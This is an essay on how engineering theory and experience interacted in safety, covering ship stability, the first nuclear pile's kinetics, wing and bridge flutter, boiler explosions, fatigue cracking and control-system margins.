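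Barnes's report said that he did not think the ship would be unsafe. This was apparently the first such curve anyone had calculated for an actual ship, so he had no others to compare it with. The Admiralty also had glowing reports from the officers who had sailed in Captain. Barnaby told the court that, given those reports, he and his colleagues saw nothing in the figures to suggest that the ship might capsize. They let experience at small angles of heel reassure them about large ones, a mistake the curve could have corrected.

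The fleet was at Vigo, in Spain, until 1 September, so a warning could easily have reached it by telegram. John Commerell, who commanded Monarch, said that with the diagram in front of him he "would not have dared to keep the Captain under sail a single night". Reed thought the officers would have carried all the sail they could to prove the Admiralty wrong. But one survivor heard Burgoyne ask for the angle of heel just before ordering the topsails lowered. Burgoyne was apparently already sailing by a limiting angle, so he would probably have used the right one if he had known it.

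Nobody was clearly responsible for telling him. Reed considered the design Coles's and Laird's responsibility, and had forbidden his staff to write "approved" on even the smallest detail. Laird believed the Admiralty shared responsibility because it had accepted the plans. The court found that the Admiralty had built the ship in deference to public opinion, and regretted that the facts about its stability had not reached its commander.

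### What the wrecks added to the theory

The Admiralty later gave each of its ships a statement of the metacentric height, the angle of greatest stability and the angle at which stability vanishes. Merchant shipping was slower to change. In 1883 the steamer Daphne capsized on the Clyde during its launch, killing more than 120 people. Its builders had never calculated a stability curve for it.

People knew from theory what to measure, but a curve alone does not show how much stability is enough. In 1939 the Finnish engineer Jaakko Rahola proposed minimum values by comparing the curves of ships that had capsized with those of ships that people considered safe. *Rahola criterion and the development of the Intact Stability Code* (Francescutto, 2019) recounts that the United Nations' shipping agency, now called the IMO, recommended standards based on his method in 1968 and made a version mandatory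 through its 2008 code.

American investigators had similar evidence from a typhoon in December 1944, when three destroyers capsized and 790 men died. Brown, in *Capsize and Stability*, reports a marked difference between the curves of the ships that sank or nearly sank and those of the survivors. He explains that nobody can fully solve the equations for a real ship rolling in a rough sea, so naval architects still start from the curve for still water and add margins for wind and waves. The margins aren't always enough. Francescutto cites two ships that exceeded the 1968 standards but still capsized in weather that was not especially severe.

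### A chain reaction slow enough to control

Captain's designers had centuries of experience with other ships, but in 1942 nobody had seen a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues were preparing to start one beneath the stands of a disused football field in Chicago. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium inside.

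When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three new neutrons come out. Some of these leak from the pile, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. If k is above 1, it grows. Just above 1, the time it takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, is

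T = l / (k − 1)

where l is the average time from one generation to the next. On 2 December 1942 the pile reached a k of about 1.0006. If a generation took one millisecond, T would be 0.001/0.0006, or about 1.7 seconds. In a minute the reaction would then grow by a factor of about four million billion if nothing slowed it down, which leaves little time for a person moving a control rod by hand.

But a few neutrons come late. In 1939 Richard Roberts and his colleagues in Washington had found that some fragments of split uranium emit neutrons seconds after the split. These delayed neutrons make up only about 0.65 per cent of the total, but they appear about 13 seconds late on average. The average generation time is therefore

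0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.0855 seconds

and T becomes 0.0855/0.0006, or about 142 seconds. A fuller calculation, which allows for some delays being much longer than others, gives about 110 seconds. In a minute the reaction does not even double.

This works only while the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. At a k of 1.0006, each prompt neutron (one released at once) produces only 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.994, new prompt neutrons, so prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction alone until k exceeds about 1.0065. At 1.01 the growth time would be about 0.3 seconds. The physicists could therefore calculate their safety margin, and they knew what would use it up.

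### How large a pile?

The group also needed to know how large to build the pile. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. For a sphere, the critical radius, at which k reaches exactly 1, is approximately

R = πM / √(k∞ − 1)

where k∞ is the multiplication factor in an infinitely large pile and M is a measure of how far neutrons wander before something absorbs them. With M at 26 centimetres and k∞ at 1.06, the radius is about 3.3 metres. If impurities in the graphite lower k∞ to 1.03, it rises to 4.7 metres and the pile needs nearly three times as much material.

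Fermi's group could measure what the formula needs on columns much too small to sustain a reaction. They put a neutron source at the bottom of a column and counted neutrons at different heights. The count fell by a constant proportion with each step up. Part of this drop came from neutrons leaking through the sides, which the physicists could calculate from the column's width. The rest gave them the ratio of k∞ − 1 to M². Their first column, at Columbia University in 1941, gave a k∞ of 0.87, so no pile of that material could sustain a reaction at any size. By the summer of 1942, with purer materials and a better arrangement, k∞ was above 1.

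The group also monitored the neutron count as they built the pile. In a pile below the critical size, stray neutrons start many short chains, and the total number of neutrons is proportional to 1/(1 − k). The total is ten times the number of stray neutrons when k is 0.9, and a hundred times when k is 0.99. The reciprocal of the count falls toward zero as the pile approaches the critical size, so plotting it during construction gives an estimate of that size. The group's measurements indicated that the pile would become critical at the 56th layer of graphite, and they built 57 layers.

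George Weil pulled out the last control rod in steps. After each step the neutron count leveled off where Fermi had predicted, until the final step, when it kept climbing, as he had also predicted. Fermi let the reaction run for some minutes at about half a watt, then stopped it.

Before taking a step that might have been dangerous, the physicists knew from theory roughly how large to build the pile and how quickly it would respond. Every number in the theory came from measurements. Unlike Barnes, Fermi did not have to persuade anyone else to use his results, because he was in charge of the experiment and stood next to it. The group still installed emergency rods and posted three men above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution.

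The calculations left out the effect of xenon-135, a gas that the reaction produces and that absorbs neutrons extremely well. In September 1944 it made the first large production reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, lose power within hours of starting up. Chicago Pile-1 had run at far too low a power to reveal the effect. The Hanford operators could overcome the xenon by loading more uranium, because engineers from the chemical company DuPont had given the reactor about 2,000 fuel channels as a margin over the 1,500 in the physicists' design.

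### Wings that take energy from the air

Experience revealed the danger of flutter before calculation did. In 1916 the tail of a Handley Page bomber shook violently in flight. Frederick Lanchester, whose theory of lift the British experts had ignored, found that the left and right elevators were flapping in opposite directions. They could do this because only long control cables connected them, so he recommended joining them with a stiff tube. Leonard Bairstow and Arthur Fage published a mathematical analysis of the problem the same year.

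A wing can bend up and down, and it can also twist. Bending alone usually dies out, because a wing moving upwards meets the air at a smaller angle and loses lift. But if the wing also twists, with its front edge tilted up as the wing rises and down as it falls, the change in lift pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving, and the air adds energy to the vibration. If the twist is instead greatest at the top and bottom of the movement, the energy gained in one part of the cycle cancels the energy lost in another.

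As an aircraft flies faster, the air's forces grow and change the natural frequencies of bending and twisting. Often the two frequencies move closer together until the motions fall into the harmful timing. Above the speed at which this happens, called the flutter speed, a disturbance grows instead of dying away, and it can grow very fast. If a wing vibrates five times a second and the amplitude increases by about 13 per cent with each vibration, a movement of 1 centimetre grows to more than 20 centimetres in five seconds.

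To calculate the flutter speed, engineers needed to know the lift on a moving wing. The circulation theory gave it for a steady one, but a vibrating wing keeps shedding vortices, which affect the lift for some time afterwards. Theodore Theodorsen, an engineer at NACA, solved this problem exactly for a thin wing in *General Theory of Aerodynamic Instability and the Mechanism of Flutter* (1935). The main part of the lift on each metre of span is

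L = 2πρUbCw

where ρ is the air's density, U the airspeed, b half the wing's front-to-back width, and w the upward speed of the air relative to the wing, measured three quarters of the way back. C, now known as Theodorsen's function, is a complex number, so it can stand for both a reduction in the lift and a delay. It depends only on ωb/U, where ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second. For a wing 2 metres wide that vibrates 3.2 times a second at 100 metres per second, ωb/U is 0.2. The lift is then about three quarters of what the steady theory gives, and it lags by about 14 degrees of a cycle. A small lag matters because flutter depends on timing.

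Theodorsen then assumed that the wing was vibrating steadily, neither growing nor dying away in its motion. The equations for bending and twisting allow this only at certain combinations of airspeed and frequency, and the lowest such airspeed is the flutter speed. Surprisingly, stiffening a wing against bending may lower the flutter speed, by bringing the bending frequency closer to the twisting frequency. Stiffening the wing against twisting usually helps more, as does moving weight forward so that bending no longer sets off a twist.

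### Calculation before the test flight

Theodorsen assumed a flat wing, small movements, and air that doesn't compress and stays attached to the surface, so engineers combined his method with tests. They shook the finished aircraft on the ground to measure its natural frequencies, put those into the calculation, and tested flexible scale models in wind tunnels. Theodorsen and his colleague Isadore Garrick published a comparison of the theory with wind tunnel experiments in 1940, the same year a related kind of self-reinforcing motion destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

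Flight tests came last. In Germany in 1935, Bernhard von Schlippe proposed making an aircraft vibrate in flight at a series of increasing speeds. If its response grew sharply from one speed to the next, flutter was near and the pilot should go no faster. The method worked on several types of aircraft, but in 1938 a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during such a test. An aircraft can go from well-damped vibration to flutter over a small range of speed, so test pilots need a calculation to know where to increase speed in smaller steps. Near the speed of sound, where Theodorsen's assumption that air does not compress fails, they also need wind-tunnel results.

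Aircraft makers, unlike Captain's builders, have to act on these calculations. American rules for airliners now require them to show by analysis and tests that an aircraft will not flutter even at 15 per cent above its design diving speed. But the analysis covers only the conditions that someone chooses to include. In 1938 E. S. Taylor and K. A. Browne showed that a propeller on a flexible mounting could wobble like a spinning top and draw energy from the air. The Lockheed Electra airliner's engine mountings were stiff enough to prevent this when intact, but its designers had not considered what would happen if one was damaged. Two Electras broke up in the air in 1959 and 1960, killing 97 people. Lockheed then strengthened the mountings, and regulators began to require flutter calculations for aircraft with broken mountings.

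## How did boilers and airframes become safer while theory lagged?

Flutter theory dealt with the way wings break. The most famous theory of steam engines dealt with how well they work. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine could get from heat, and found that the limit depends only on the two temperatures between which the engine runs. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

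1 − Tc/Th

where Th is the temperature of the steam and Tc that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. James Watt's engines used steam at as little as 5 pounds per square inch above the pressure of the atmosphere, or about 108°C. With a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 18 per cent. At 100 pounds per square inch the steam is at about 170°C, and the limit rises to 29 per cent. Carnot's theory is therefore an argument for raising the pressure, and it is no help in judging whether the boiler will hold. Few engineers read Carnot before the middle of the century, but they already knew from experience that high pressure saved fuel. Watt had opposed it as too dangerous.

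The theory of bursting was simple. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is pr/t, where p is the pressure, r the radius and t the thickness of the metal. A typical boiler on the Mississippi was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron, so at 110 pounds per square inch the stress was 110 × 21/0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. A riveted seam in good iron could stand about three times that. But corrosion thinned the iron, operators weighted the safety valves, and plates weakened when the water fell too low to cool them. Although the formula was right, nobody knew the actual thickness, pressure or strength of a boiler in service.

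### Explosions on the western rivers

The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people, according to an essay by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). In 1830, after an explosion at Memphis killed perhaps 60 people, the Treasury agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a society of mechanics and scientists in Philadelphia. The federal government had never paid for private research before.

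Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the experimenters tested popular beliefs. Steamboat men thought only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. The experimenters took boilers to an abandoned quarry, raised the pressure gradually, and got explosions just as deadly. One steam engineer believed water added to an overheated boiler would turn at once into explosive steam, but in the Institute's tests, adding water to very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. They also disproved the idea that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then blew up.

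This last belief survived for decades, because people found it hard to accept that ordinary steam could do so much damage. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, gives the explanation. When a boiler tears open, the pressure drops, and water far above its normal boiling point turns rapidly to steam. Marten, a British boiler inspector, was writing in 1866, and a jury in Leicester had blamed decomposed steam for an explosion that same year. He had collected records of 1,046 explosions and could assign a cause to 649 of them:

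- 145 to worn or corroded boilers
- 137 to excess pressure, including wedged or overloaded safety valves
- 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs
- 119 to the collapse of internal tubes, usually because they were too weak
- 114 to low water, deposits on the plates or bad setting in the brickwork
- 9 to outside causes such as lightning

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred people. The law required two inspections a year but did not specify what inspectors should check, and the boat's owner paid them five dollars each time. A second law, in 1852, was much stricter. It capped a boiler's working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors also licensed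 engineers, and boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers, so we can compare rates to see whether the laws worked. The table averages the paper's yearly figures.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
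|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44.5 | 238 |
| 1833–37 | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1839–43 | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

The rate of explosions fell by more than four fifths before the second law (1852) took effect. It halved around the time of the first law, but Langlois and colleagues found no effect of that law beyond the existing trend. The second law did have a clear effect. Langlois and colleagues estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, compared with an actual 2.2. By 1860 the estimated rate without the law was 3.7 and the actual rate was 2.2, so the law may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

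The water test gets much of the credit for making boilers safer, and it needs very little theory. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler usually leaks or splits in the test without exploding. A boiler that passes has a known safety margin on that day, whatever the state of its iron.

The "doctor pump", which came into wide use just before 1852, probably deserves some of the credit for making steamboat boilers safer. Most explosions happened at or near landings. Older pumps ran off the main shaft, so they stopped feeding the boiler when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. The doctor pump ran separately, so it could keep feeding the boiler. Steamboat men knew that low water and explosions went together, although they had the wrong explanation.

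Langlois and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their suggestion that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. The explosion rate had halved before the Institute reported in 1836, and the report had a separate printing of only 500 copies. A government summary followed in 1849, with a printing of 10,000.

One device, the Evans safety guard, did come directly from the Institute's research. It contained an alloy that was supposed to melt and give a warning when the boiler became too hot. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, recounts that the Treasury had it installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855 to guard against careless engineers. It apparently didn't work well, and the engineers also resented losing control of their machinery. They called it "humbug" and had got rid of it by the early 1860s.

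### Insurers pay for inspection

British factories had no such law. Recorded explosions of land boilers rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, and deaths rose from 209 to 710, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Part of the increase came from better records and the growing number of boilers. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had been in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

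Factory owners began to pay for inspection themselves. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1854, employed engineers to examine its members' boilers. Insurance companies soon both inspected boilers and paid for any damage, so they lost money when an inspector missed a defect. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* puts the cost of inspection at about half of all premiums. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects in American boilers and considered 22,077 of them dangerous.

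In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson. In the 1860s, explosions of land boilers alone had killed about 70 people a year in Britain. The Hartford insurance company had inspected some American boilers since 1866, but many owners bought no insurance and most states had no boiler rules. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported 170 American explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, from Hartford's records.

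In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a national code in 1914. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and one accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. Most states eventually wrote the code into law. Explosions became rare in America, but steel was also improving and electric motors were replacing many small steam engines, so it is hard to say how much the code contributed. In Britain most of the decline came earlier, which suggests it was due to inspection and to the official inquiries that followed each explosion after 1882.

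### A warning to programmers

In the essay that IEEE PSES reprinted, Leveson compares boilers with software that controls dangerous machines. She argues that engineers had learned a lot about engines but little about why boilers burst, so their safety devices often failed. She thinks programmers repeated the mistake when they had separate teams write versions of the same program and chose the output by vote. The method came from hardware, where components wear out at random and seldom fail together. Software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, and experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separate teams make these mistakes independently.

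She recommends running experiments to find out which methods work and, until then, using simple designs with hardware backups. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had replaced the usual hardware interlocks with software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses.

The Evans guard supports Leveson's warning about safety devices. But her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* goes further, saying that effective procedures had to wait until people understood how boilers generate steam, well after 1850. That doesn't fit the western rivers, where explosion rates had been falling since the 1820s. Software may be the harder case, because it has nothing like the water test. A boiler that holds 165 pounds of pressure will hold 110 soon afterward, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next, which is one reason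 some engineers want proofs about software.

### When does a crack run?

Metal can also fail from cracks that nobody has noticed. In 1921 A. A. Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, explained why some cracks stay put and others suddenly run. A stretched plate stores energy, like a spring. As a crack grows, the material on either side of it relaxes and releases some of this energy, but making new surfaces takes energy. The energy released by each extra millimetre increases with the length of the crack, while the energy needed stays the same. Beyond a certain length, the crack therefore keeps growing without any extra load. For a crack of length 2a through a wide plate, the stress at which this happens is

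σ = √(2Eγ/πa)

where E is the stiffness of the material and γ the energy needed to make each unit of surface.

Griffith's formula worked for glass but greatly underestimated the strength of metals, because metal at the tip of a crack stretches permanently and absorbs far more energy than the new surfaces do. George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, found a way round this in the 1950s. He described the loading at the tip by a single quantity, the stress intensity:

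K = σ√(πa)

The crack runs when K reaches a critical value, the material's toughness, which engineers measure by pulling cracked samples apart. Suppose an aluminium alloy has a toughness of 30 megapascals times the square root of a metre, and the stress is 100 megapascals. Then a is (30/100)²/π, or 0.029 metres, so the plate can withstand a crack up to about 57 millimetres long. If the stress doubles, the limit falls to 14 millimetres.

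In 1943, American yards were welding hulls to save time. Of roughly 2,700 Liberty ships, the standard wartime freighters, about 400 developed fractures, and some broke in two. The steel turned brittle in the cold, and cracks often started at the square corners of hatches. In a riveted hull a crack tended to stop at the edge of a plate, but in a welded one it could keep going. The yards rounded the corners and riveted straps along the hulls to stop cracks, and these measures helped years before Irwin published his fracture formula.

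### A test that strengthened the sample

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. On every flight, its fuselage stretched when the cabin was pressurised and relaxed when the pressure was released. Repeated loading like this can cause fatigue, in which cracks form and grow at stresses far too low to break the metal at once. De Havilland's engineers tested a section of fuselage that survived about 18,000 pressurisations. But in January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean after roughly 1,290 and 900 flights, killing 56 people.

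Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights. Stress at the corners of the windows was much higher than the designers had thought. The original test had not revealed the danger because the engineers had first loaded the test section to twice its working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal at the corners, and when the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed it and slowed any later cracking. The overload, much like the one boiler inspectors used, had made the test section more durable than the aircraft in service.

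Designers then added straps and spare load paths so that a structure could survive the failure of one part. In the early 1960s Paul Paris and his colleagues showed that how far a crack grows in each loading cycle depends on how much the stress intensity at the crack's tip changes during that cycle. Engineers could then assume that a new aircraft already had cracks and calculate how long they would take to become dangerous. If a crack needs 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size that inspectors can reliably find to the critical length, inspecting every 4,000 flights gives them several chances to catch it. American rules have required this approach, called damage tolerance, for new airliner designs since 1978. Safety still depends on inspection, as it does with boilers, but engineers now use theory to help decide how often to inspect.

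### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 lost 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The pilots landed it, but a flight attendant had been swept out and killed. The 737 predated the 1978 rules. Straps divided its skin into ten-inch squares, and Boeing expected a tear to open a small flap and release the pressure safely, even if the crack was 40 inches long. Its engineers had checked this by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised fuselage. They had also pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design goal, without producing a major crack.

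That section was new, properly glued and dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew short flights in salty air, and its skin panels had come unglued in places. Salt water got between them, and tiny cracks formed at many rivet holes in the same row. The simple form of Irwin's formula applies to a single, isolated crack. When a row of equal cracks covers four fifths of the distance between the holes, the stress intensity at their tips is more than 50% higher than for a single crack of the same length. The cracks can then join almost at once, and on the Aloha aircraft they formed a tear too long for the straps to stop.

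Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls the Aloha accident an "epistemic accident", one that happens because engineers held a false belief for good reasons. He contrasts it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small faults combine in a way that will probably never recur. An epistemic accident is likely to recur until someone finds the false belief. Downer argues that if the Aloha aircraft had disappeared into the sea, others would have failed in the same way.

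Downer also considers epistemic accidents unavoidable, which seems too strong for the Aloha accident. Boeing had been warning airlines about the faulty bonding since the 1970s, and regulators had ordered inspections of some of the joints the year before. Official investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance. Downer replies that the airline faced few if any sanctions, and that cracks are hard to recognise as a warning until someone knows what they can do. He is more convincing when he says that epistemic accidents are more likely when engineers go beyond their experience, as bridge builders have repeatedly done. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composites because they would lose the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails. In 1980 the head of the US aviation regulator told Congress that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

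## When has trusted theory led designers into danger?

Bridge builders have sometimes gone beyond their experience because a trusted theory implied they could. A theory can be right about everything it covers and still lead to an accident if designers use it to justify leaving out steel that would also have protected the bridge against something the theory doesn't cover. This happened at the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November.

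### Why a heavy bridge seems to need no truss

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables. A heavy vehicle pulls the cables out of shape, so the deck dips under it and rises elsewhere. Nineteenth-century engineers limited this movement by running deep trusses along the deck. In the 1880s the Austrian engineer Josef Melan worked out how much the cables themselves limit it. A cable that already carries a heavy deck resists being pulled into a new shape, much as a taut string does. Melan's deflection theory accounts for this resistance, while the older elastic theory treated the cables as if they kept their original shape.

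The horizontal pull in the cables from the weight of the bridge is

H = wL²/8f

where w is the weight per foot, L the span and f the sag of the cables. The Tacoma bridge weighed 5,700 pounds per foot, and its main span was 2,800 feet with a sag of 232 feet, so H was about 24 million pounds. To push half of the span up by a foot and the other half down by a foot, in a smooth wave, takes a force at the crest of

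Hk² + EIk⁴

on each foot of deck. Here k is 2π/L, and EI is the stiffness of the girders or trusses. The first term, from the cables, comes to about 120 pounds. The second, for girders of the size used at Tacoma, is only about 4 pounds, so the girders looked almost dispensable.

Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer, used Melan's theory on the Manhattan Bridge of 1909. According to *The 1940 Narrows Bridge*, by Washington State's transport department (WSDOT), an article about that work made him the theory's leading proponent. In 1933 he and Frederick Lienhard extended the theory to wind from the side. When wind pushes the deck sideways, the hangers tilt and pull it back, which passes part of the load to the cables. The cables can take up to half of the steady wind pressure, according to a PDHonline course text. By this reasoning, a long bridge could be narrow as well as shallow.

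### Eight feet instead of twenty-five

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, first designed the Tacoma bridge with trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. Federal officials thought this too expensive. Moisseiff offered a design for about $7 million, with solid steel girders only 8 feet deep. The deck was 39 feet wide between the cables, or 1/72 of the main span, which made it narrower for its length than any earlier bridge.

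STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) quotes the three engineers who reviewed the design in August 1938. They had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and girders, but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They wrote that deflection theory had "proven beyond doubt" that the narrow deck was no structural concern, and they cited the George Washington Bridge in New York, which had no stiffening truss. That bridge was no precedent for a light one, because its deck weighed 31,590 pounds per foot, more than five times as much as Tacoma's (Invention & Technology, *A Bridge That Didn’t Collapse*). Another reviewer, T. L. Condron, recommended considering a wider deck, though he admitted he was not qualified to check the design.

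The deck moved up and down in the wind even during construction. Moisseiff had seen smaller movements on two of his other bridges and was not alarmed. Eldridge disliked the design, but he was not alarmed either. He told a newspaper that it allowed for the strain from a four-foot bounce "with a large factor of safety".

He was right about steady loads. STRUCTURE (2018) reports that the designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles per hour. A wind's steady push grows with the square of its speed, so a wind of 42 miles per hour pushes only about an eighth as hard. On the morning of 7 November the wind rose from 38 to 42 miles per hour, and the deck, which had been moving up and down, began to twist. It rolled 45 degrees each way, 12 times a minute. Soon after 11 o'clock most of the main span dropped into the water. The three people who had been on it had crawled to safety.

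Deflection theory treats the wind as a fixed force. But when a deck twists, it changes the airflow around it, which can twist the deck further, as in the flutter of aircraft wings. A calculation with fixed forces cannot reveal this effect. Deep trusses had protected earlier bridges against it, but by the 1930s designers thought of trusses mainly as a way to handle traffic and sideways movement.

In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, the official investigators, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces engineers usually considered, and that rules for static stiffness do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces (conclusions reprinted in STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 2*). They blamed the bridge's extreme flexibility and thought a slipping cable band had probably started the twisting. Engineers still argue about the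 details, but most now call the final motion torsional flutter.

The investigators also wrote that nobody had realised that wind could do to such a large bridge what it had done to smaller ones. According to WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published an article four months after the collapse that reviewed more than a century of suspension bridges damaged or destroyed by wind. He concluded that engineers had "simply" forgotten them. Tacoma is a doubtful example of what Downer calls an epistemic accident, because the profession had once known about the danger.

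Engineers at Tacoma could accurately measure every quantity in deflection theory, but this didn't show them that the bridge was outside the range where the theory holds. Since the collapse, the US government has required wind-tunnel tests of a model for any bridge built with federal money. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the road that let the wind through. Designers still use deflection theory, and they analyze the effects of wind separately.

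### A collapse every thirty years?

In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 accidents and found a pattern in some of the most prominent: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and two steel box-girder bridges that failed during construction in 1970, in Wales and Australia. Each type of bridge had a good record until designers took it beyond earlier examples. A factor that hardly mattered in small bridges, such as the buckling of a compressed part, became decisive in large ones. Sibly and Walker thought that engineers had gradually forgotten what their methods were based on and where they stopped being valid.

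The gaps between the dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker suggested that one generation of engineers may fail to pass on what it knows to the next. But the forensic engineer Sean Brady notes that they called the timing only "a point for discussion".

The even spacing of the five collapses is weak evidence of a regular pattern, because it may result from which collapses were chosen. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, there would be about a 1 in 1,400 chance that every gap was at least 28 years. That figure holds only if whoever chose the five didn't know their dates. A list of 20 well-known collapses contains 15,504 different sets of five, and about 11 of those sets would be at least this evenly spaced by luck. Sibly and Walker had reasons for their choice, but they left out other failures that might have counted, including the Niagara–Clifton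 suspension bridge, which fell in 1889.

A prediction is a better test. In the early 1990s the engineer Henry Petroski suggested that the next major failure would come around 2000, probably in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. None fell, and in American Scientist (2004) he counted two new footbridges as the failure instead. The bridges, one in Paris and one in London, swayed so much that they had to close within days of opening. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and when a bridge sways they match their steps to its movement to keep their balance, which makes it sway more. Designers had ignored these sideways forces because they had never mattered before.

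The footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's explanation well, but they fit the cycle only if a swaying footbridge counts as the same sort of event as the fall of the Tay Bridge with a train and 75 passengers. Petroski expected the next failure around 2030. Five or six cases are enough reason to take the warning about forgotten limits seriously, but too few to establish a cycle.

### A controller with no margin

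The people on the London footbridge made the swaying worse by reacting to it. Control engineers use feedback to steady machines. In an autopilot, for example, sensors measure how far an aircraft has strayed and a controller moves the rudder to bring it back. Every correction arrives slightly late. When the aircraft oscillates at a certain frequency, the delay is half a cycle, so the correction pushes the aircraft the way it is already going. If that correction is as large as the error, the oscillation doesn't die away.

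Engineers use two margins to measure how far a machine is from this point. The gain margin is the factor by which the machine could respond more strongly than expected before the oscillation sustained itself. If the late correction is half as large as the error, the gain margin is 2. The phase margin is the extra delay the machine can tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle. For an oscillation of one cycle per second, a phase margin of 60 degrees allows an extra sixth of a second. Some machines, such as a rocket balanced on its exhaust, also become unstable if they respond too weakly.

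In the 1960s control theory became much more mathematical. Engineers wrote down equations for the machine, chose a quantity to minimize that combined squared errors with squared control effort, and calculated the controller that made its average as small as possible. The most famous version, called LQG, assumes linear equations and random disturbances that follow a bell curve. It includes a filter that uses the model to estimate what the sensors do not measure. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström list automatic design and an absolute scale of merit among its attractions. They say engineers used it for spacecraft and aircraft, where good models were often available.

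When the sensors measure the machine's full state, the optimal controller has very good stability margins. The machine stays stable even if its response falls to half of what the designer expected or rises without limit, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. Many people hoped for similar margins when a filter has to estimate the state from incomplete measurements, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that none are guaranteed.

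His proof is a single example, a machine with two equations:

dx/dt = x + y

dy/dt = y + mu

The sensor measures x, with some noise, but not y. The controller chooses u, and m is the strength of the machine's response, which the designer believes to be 1. Doyle showed that the optimal controller can keep the machine steady only if m is less than

1 + 1/(fd)

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Here q is the weight the designer gives to errors compared with effort, and σ is the strength of the disturbances. If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, so the system becomes unstable when the machine responds 1 per cent more strongly than expected. If they are both 9,600, then 0.01 per cent is enough. No choice of q and σ allows more than 6.25 per cent.

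The filter causes the trouble because it predicts y by assuming that m is exactly 1. When m is different, the controller acts on a false estimate. Doyle added that control engineers had often raised q and σ, believing this made a design less sensitive to errors. In his example, it makes the design more sensitive to them.

Later researchers found related problems in controllers that act in separate time steps, as computers do. In a version of Doyle's example in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a response only 0.07 per cent too strong makes the system unstable. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) shows that such controllers have no guaranteed fixed margin, even with full measurement.

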